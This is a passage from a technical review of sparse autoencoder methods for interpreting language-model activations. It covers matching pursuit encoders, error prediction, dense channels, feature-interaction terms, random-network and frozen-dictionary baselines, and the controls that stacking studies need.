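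On four vision models, the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance than the one-step SAEs at comparable L0. Costa and colleagues call this indirect evidence that it captures some of the hidden features. They did not split the remaining error into linear and nonlinear parts, so the connection to the nonlinear error in Gemma 2 is untested. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, they also trained SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits, with ten active latents. As the dictionary grew, the matching pursuit SAE kept improving after the one-step SAEs had stopped. Part of the error remaining in very wide dictionaries could therefore come from the encoder, although images of digits are very different from a language model's activations.

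Their most interesting result concerns models such as CLIP, which map images and captions into one space. One-step SAEs trained on both learned mostly separate latents for images and for text. With matching pursuit, many latents responded to both. The proposed reason is that the early steps subtract whatever is specific to images or to captions, leaving the content that the two share. If this is right, it also supports stacking, because a second dictionary would be trained on the same kind of remainder. But a latent would also respond to both if the late steps used it to correct small errors on all sorts of inputs. Examining the images and text that activate these latents could distinguish the two explanations.

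The evidence is less favourable for language models. Chanin (2025, *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*) trained matching pursuit SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 300 million tokens. They explained more variance than BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0 (85 and 265). But classifiers using one or 16 of their latents were worse at detecting concepts in text, across a collection of more than 140 datasets. They also showed more feature absorption, although handling hierarchy was a main reason for the design. Some took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Chanin describes the comparison as informal.

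The compound latent from the code and Python example shows why absorption might get worse. Its inner product with the activation (1, 1) is 1.41, compared with 1 for each correct latent, so a greedy search selects the compound latent and stops with no error. Training therefore favors keeping it.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a second problem. On synthetic data with known features, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions, but their directions and activations matched the true features poorly. The data had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including correlated and nested ones, with about 34 active at a time. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models are also thought to have fewer latents than there are true features.

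Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, while the other types of SAE explained less of the variance. They conclude that matching pursuit SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

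Chance alone can produce this pattern. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a random vector can typically remove about 1.7% of the vector's squared length. In 256 dimensions, it can remove about 5%. A method that searches the whole dictionary at every step can accumulate many such small gains from latents whose features are absent. A second-stage SAE that takes the error as input can also find accidental matches, so chance could also explain a stack's better reconstruction.

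Smith had a related worry that, because the model probably doesn't run an iterative search to read its own activations, a powerful search might find features the model doesn't use. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can implement such algorithms, so a model could in principle use features that a one-step encoder cannot read. It is still unknown whether trained language models run such searches.

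O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt replaced the encoder with a network that had an extra layer and found that its latents for GPT-2 could be easier to interpret than an ordinary SAE's, so more powerful encoders do not always make latents worse. Vompa proposes another design that starts from a one-step estimate, uses the remainder to correct all the strengths together and keeps only the largest. Greedy subtraction did better on language models, where a few strengths are much larger than the rest. The difference was smaller on vision models, whose strengths are more even. A comparison of encoders on one kind of model may therefore not hold for another.

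### Predicting the error from earlier parts of the model

Another approach uses information beyond the SAE's input activation. In Gemma 2, the residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's residual stream and the outputs of layer 20's attention and MLP blocks. Gemma Scope has SAEs for all of these. If a feature is missing from the dictionary for the layer-20 residual stream but present in one of the others, that other SAE's output should help predict the layer-20 error.

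Engels and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression from the output of each earlier SAE to the layer-20 error, using SAEs with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60. Each regression predicted between 6% and 10% of the whole error and between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part. These figures are modest, but researchers studying circuits could use the regressions to trace part of an error node back to latents in earlier components.

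The output of the layer-20 SAE itself predicted far more, about 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that output. We can make the relationship exact. Write the SAE's output as its best linear prediction from the activation plus a remainder $s(x)$:

$$\hat{x} = Ax + a + s(x)$$

The error is then

$$x - \hat{x} = (I - A)x - a - s(x)$$

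No linear map of the activation can predict any of $s(x)$, so the nonlinear error is exactly $-s(x)$. Because $s(x)$ is part of $\hat{x}$, $\hat{x}$ partly predicts the nonlinear error whenever the SAE's output is not a linear function of its input.

In the earlier example, a feature has strengths 0, 1 and 2, and its latent becomes active only above 1.5, so the SAE outputs 0, 0 and 2. The nonlinear errors are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and the SAE's output predicts 25% of their variance. But the dictionary already contains the only feature, so this prediction is not evidence of missing features.

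Some of the success with earlier components could have the same cause. The residual stream changes gradually from layer to layer, so the layer-19 SAE probably has some of the same errors as the layer-20 SAE. Its output would then resemble $\hat{x}$ and predict $s(x)$ for the same reason. The attention and MLP outputs are less susceptible to this problem because they are only part of the layer-20 SAE's input.

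Testing individual latents would be more specific. If a latent in an earlier SAE predicts the layer-20 error, and no latent in the layer-20 dictionary is active on the same tokens, the dictionary probably lacks that feature. If the dictionary does have such a latent, the regression is correcting its strength or direction. The overall percentages combine these cases. Most of the nonlinear error could not be predicted from any one earlier SAE. This unpredicted part may contain features that those SAEs also miss, distortion specific to layer 20, or structure that a linear regression cannot use.

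### A dense channel

The linear part of the error suggests a different remedy. Engels and colleagues propose adding a dense channel to the SAE, a small linear map that is always on:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + UVx$$

Here $V$ reduces the activation to $r$ numbers and $U$ turns these back into a full-length vector. They did not build this, but Deng and colleagues trained a similar 24-dimensional module.

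The choice of $r$ matters as much as the choice of L0. If $r$ equals the number of dimensions, the channel can copy the whole activation, leaving nothing for the SAE to reconstruct. A small channel tests what the linear error consists of. If the error came from thousands of missing features in different directions, a channel with 24 dimensions could capture only a small part of it. If most of the error lay in a few dimensions, a small channel would be enough to remove that part, and a second dictionary would waste many latents on it.

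Without training a new SAE, one could fit the regression from the activation to the error with limits of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions and record how much of the error each version predicts. A steep rise followed by a plateau would support a dense channel, while a slow, steady rise would suggest many separate directions. But a steep rise would not rule out sparse features, because a few dimensions can hold many of them in superposition.

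A dense channel is also harder to interpret than a dictionary. Its $r$ numbers have no preferred axes, because rotating them and changing $U$ to compensate gives the same output. To learn what the channel represents, someone would have to look for meaningful directions inside it, perhaps by training another SAE on those numbers.

### Interactions between features

A dense channel is still linear. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that the error contains information about how features combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis", and a sum with one fixed direction per feature cannot represent this difference. Claflin therefore added a component that predicts the error from the SAE's latent strengths.

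The component has a linear part and a nonlinear part. The nonlinear part gives latent $i$ a list of 300 learned numbers, $v_i$, and computes for each position in the list

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i v_i f_i\big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} v_i v_j\, f_i f_j$$

If two latents have strengths 2 and 3 and $v_i = 1$ for both, this equals (25 − 13)/2 = 6, the product of the strengths. It is zero unless both latents are active. The short form on the left avoids separately calculating each of the about 1.25 billion pairs that 50,000 latents form. A small network then turns the 300 results into a correction to the reconstruction.

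Claflin used the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents. In the first experiment, the new component was trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text to predict the error of an already trained SAE. This reduced the reconstruction error on validation data by 23.4%, from 0.367 to 0.281. In the second, the SAE and the component were trained together, and the error was 0.162, which is 41.3% lower than the 0.275 for an SAE alone.

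Most of this improvement has little to do with interactions. In the first experiment, the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction by size and the nonlinear part 4.5%. The linear part adds a vector $w_i$ for each latent in proportion to its strength. If it uses the same active latents as the decoder, the two sums merge:

$$\sum_i f_i d_i + \sum_i f_i w_i = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i + w_i)$$

This is an ordinary decoder with different directions. The parameter counts fit this reading, because the added components make up about a third of the total, as expected if a second decoder were added to the SAE's encoder and decoder. The same SAE could have learned these directions, so the linear gain would be evidence that the original decoder was poorly fitted. Claflin instead suggests that this part of the gain may reflect combinations of features that a much larger SAE could learn.

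The baselines support the simpler explanation. For the first comparison, Claflin kept only the 250 strongest latents on each token, which produced the SAE error of 0.367. Elsewhere the paper reports an error of 0.136 for the trained SAE, lower than the joint model's 0.162. If these figures are on the same scale, adding the new component did not beat the best ordinary SAE in the study. The larger gain in the second experiment also can't be attributed to joint training, because the two experiments started from different errors.

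Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear part is efficient, achieving 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters. The 16.5% comes from a test that inserts the reconstruction into the model and measures how much the model's predictions change. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9% and the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

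Even a larger gain from products would not prove that the model represents interactions. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for code, with direction (1, 0), and a compound latent for Python code, with direction (1, 1). If both are active with strength 1 on the activation (1, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 1), which counts the code feature twice. A product term can correct the SAE's mistake by subtracting the extra (1, 0) whenever both latents are active. True interactions also don't always require products, because an ordinary latent can detect that two features occur together and add a direction of its own.

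To look for real interactions, Claflin trained a second SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the 300 numbers inside the component. One latent responded differently to texts that varied in formality and emotion. Changing that latent's strength altered the model's preference for four groups of words, such as "therefore" and "totally", in a way that depended on both properties together (p = 0.027). Many SAE studies lack such a direct test of an effect on the model. But Claflin tested only one latent, picked for its strong response to these texts, and the result is only moderately significant. The text that most activated such latents consisted of words like "that" and closing brackets, with no clear meaning.

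As a control, Claflin also trained a second SAE on the first SAE's error and reports no significant improvement in reconstruction. This conflicts with the results of Gadgil and colleagues, whose later stages removed most of the remaining error. Claflin does not give the size or L0 of the second SAE. If it trained on the same 5 million tokens as the interaction component, it had a twentieth of the data that Engels and colleagues needed for their second dictionaries to converge, so the lack of improvement may be due more to insufficient training than to the error itself.

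## Whether the scores show that features were recovered

A good score is evidence that a second dictionary found missing features only if the score would have been lower with no features missing. Even if the first dictionary contains every feature, a second one trained on the remaining noise and distortion could improve the reconstruction and have latents that are easy to explain. Researchers have used random networks, partly random dictionaries and artificial data to measure how high the usual scores can go in similar cases.

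### Better reconstruction

A dictionary can explain part of an error that contains nothing to learn. If the error were pure Gaussian noise, equally strong in all 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's activations, a dictionary with two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, could keep the 60 entries largest in magnitude from each error vector. Those entries would hold about 13% of the variance, so the dictionary would explain that much of the error.

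If 60 directions instead held 46% of the noise's variance, 60 active latents could reproduce that 46% exactly, leaving an FVU of 0.54. Engels and colleagues got the same FVU for their SAE trained on linear error, so their result is evidence of features only if noise with the same covariance as the error gives a higher FVU.

An SAE can reconstruct data well without finding its features, even when the data consists entirely of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200 random ones. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

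When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

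This data is probably more crowded than a language model's activations. By the rough estimate in the previous section, interference at each detector would be 0.45 here, compared with 0.13 for Gemma 2 9B. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that an SAE could learn the directions despite the crowding.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried the four types on SynthSAEBench, the larger synthetic dataset by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. TopK again matched the true features best. Raising its number of active latents from 20 to 100 increased the average similarity from 0.64 to 0.83, but in Bal's toy network, more active latents made the dictionary worse. So a stack's high total L0 isn't enough to tell whether its features are good or bad.

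### Interpretability scores for random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any latents that people can explain must come from the text or the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with randomised copies. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Others kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) or used the model's weights from before training.

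They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens and scored 100 random latents from each by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the network's input no longer depended on the text.

In an SAE trained on an untrained model, one latent was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. The same can happen with an SAE's error, because the error is a function of the activation. If the first SAE reconstructs "trainers" slightly wrong in the same way each time, a second dictionary can learn a latent for "trainers" even though the first already has one.

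Heap and colleagues also point out that multiplying a sparse sum of directions by a matrix gives another sparse sum, with new directions but the same strengths. Known features reappear in Gemma 2's linear error for the same reason, so some latents trained on that error should be interpretable whether or not the first autoencoder missed any features.

Heap and colleagues cite cases in which the scores worked, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* found that the scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues likewise saw a larger gap in their smallest model. In another study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because individual words are already rare and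 meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* tested whether high scores came only from using the text that activates a latent most strongly. The scores fell with randomly chosen text, but SAE latents still scored higher than the baseline directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average score of 0.866 for neurons trained to be sparsely active, compared with 0.667 for ordinary neurons in a network of the same width.

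So the score does measure something, but both comparisons were between sparse units and denser ones. All second-stage latents are sparse, whatever their training target, so they would score well too.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that separates trained from random networks better. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens. The entropy is zero if a latent is active on a single token and three bits if it is equally active on eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones most latents remained active on only one or a few tokens. Some latents in the trained models were active on many tokens and still easy to explain.

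A stacking study could report the same two numbers for its second-stage latents. Latents that score high on both would be more than word detectors. But the contrast latent for Python from the second section would also score high on both, because it is active on varied text and easy to explain.

### Downstream tasks with partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues ran another test in which they kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. The main experiment used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, trained on 500 million tokens. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder directions. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction change, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

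| | Explained variance | Concept detection with one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, close to the trained SAE's 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

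This criticism is fair, but the scores are still somewhat useful. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Across models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on concept detection and causal editing, with only three training runs per SAE.

The soft-frozen baseline can also learn partly correct feature directions. Adding 0.8 times a latent's random starting direction to 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction gives a vector of length 1 that satisfies the constraint. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature, and the constraint doesn't prevent its encoder from detecting that feature accurately. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given feature's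 exact direction, but a partly correct direction can still be useful.

Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the highest possible similarity to about 0.3. Explained variance then fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but concept detection fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

So these scores depend only weakly on whether the directions are right. Automated interpretability and concept detection both use a latent's activations and ignore the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so neither can distinguish a feature's true direction from a contrast. Concept detection scores also tend to rise with the number of latents, because among tens of thousands some will match a concept by chance. A stack of eight dictionaries has eight times as many candidates as its first stage.

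RAVEL does use the directions, but a trained SAE can score only slightly higher than a frozen one. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and detected concepts exactly at chance. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Without a similar baseline for the models that Gadgil and colleagues used, the stack's leads of 0.005 or less over the wide SAE are hard to interpret.

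### New and stable directions

A second-stage latent whose direction closely matches that of a first-stage latent is probably a copy. But low similarity doesn't show that a latent is a feature the first stage missed, because random directions also have low similarity to existing latents. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with the nearest of 16,000 others. We would therefore expect the low similarities that Koriagin and colleagues report whether their second-stage latents are missed features or noise.

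Stability across training runs rules out more. If the error were equally strong noise in every dimension, different runs would learn unrelated directions, and stability would be near the chance level of 0.10 for Gemma 2 2B. But this level assumes that latents can point anywhere. If they were all random directions within the same 60 dimensions, the nearest of half a million candidates would have a similarity of about 0.56, close to the stack's 0.583. The error is unlikely to be that concentrated in all eight stages, but the right chance level still depends on its covariance. Copies and contrasts would also recur across runs if the first stages were similar.

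### Controls for a stacking experiment

The most direct control for the fit is to train the second SAE, with unchanged settings, on random noise with the error's estimated mean and covariance. If the SAE trained on the real error has a much lower FVU than the one trained on noise, the error contains structure beyond its covariance. Repeating the noise run several times would also give the correct chance level for stability.

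This control is too easy to pass for interpretability scores. Newly drawn noise has no connection to the text, so latents trained on it should score near chance, as in the control by Heap and colleagues. A harder comparison would be to train the latents on noise but score them on the real error.

The noise control also needs changing for SAE Boost, where the second encoder reads the original activation. No encoder could predict independent noise from the activation, so almost any real error would look structured by comparison. A second stage with a frozen random encoder would be a better baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE being tested, using several random seeds, and comparing each metric separately.

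To test whether stacking was necessary, researchers need to compare the stacked dictionaries with a single wide dictionary that has the same number of latents, the same measured L0, the same training compute and a learning rate chosen for it.

A search for duplicates should compare activations as well as directions. One method is to predict each second-stage latent's strength from the strengths of a few first-stage latents. In the code and Python example, the first-stage latent has strength 0.85 on other code and 1.38 on Python. The contrast latent for Python has strength 0 on other code and 0.33 on Python, so a linear function of the first-stage strength predicts it exactly. This test would flag the contrast latent even though its direction looks new. It could also flag a real feature that always accompanies a known one, so a match is a reason to investigate further.

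Researchers should also score each stage separately on the same text and report the share of its latents that are still active.

Causal tests should change one second-stage latent at a time. Researchers could subtract the latent's contribution from the original activation and measure how the model's predictions change. As a control, they could subtract a vector of the same length taken from a dictionary trained on noise, which would show how much any change of that size affects the predictions. They could also add the latent's direction on text where the latent is inactive. Adding the contrast direction for Python should make Python more likely but also weaken the model's representation of code, which would show that the direction is a mixture.

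Synthetic data would let researchers count recovered features directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SAEs with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench data with 16,384 features, and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096. For comparison, it includes an "oracle" that has the exact directions and strengths of those 4,096 features. The oracle could serve as a frozen first stage, because its error would consist only of the other 12,288 features. Replacing it with a trained SAE would show how much the SAE's distortions interfere with the second stage.

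The opposite test would use data containing only 4,096 features and a first stage that has learned them all. The second dictionary's scores would then provide a baseline for when no features are missing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum test, since a method that fails on data built from linear features is unlikely to work on a language model.

The table shows which of these controls the three main studies ran. For SAE Boost, the closest control to a wide dictionary is the extended SAE, which adds new latents to the frozen first stage.

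| Control | Gemma 2 error split | Boosting | SAE Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage trained on matched noise | No | No | No |
| Wide dictionary with as many latents | No | Yes | Partly (extended SAE) |
| Same L0 | No | Target only | Close (extended SAE 3 to 9 higher) |
| Same training compute | No | No (stack took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long) | Same number of tokens |
| Search for duplicates of first-stage latents | No | Not in the published version | Partly, by direction |
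| Scores for each stage | Second stage only | No | Yes, but on different texts |
| Causal tests of single second-stage latents | No | No | No |
| Second stage tested on known features | No | No | No |
| Several training runs | No | Yes, five | No |

Some of these studies ran related tests that don't isolate the second stage. Engels and colleagues put whole parts of the error back into the model. They also used synthetic data to check their regression, but not to check their second SAEs. Gadgil and colleagues removed groups of 20 latents chosen from the entire stack, so first-stage latents could account for some or all of the effect.

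Adding the missing noise control would take little compute. For Gemma 2, it would require training one more SAE on about 100 million random vectors, which could be drawn without running the language model again.
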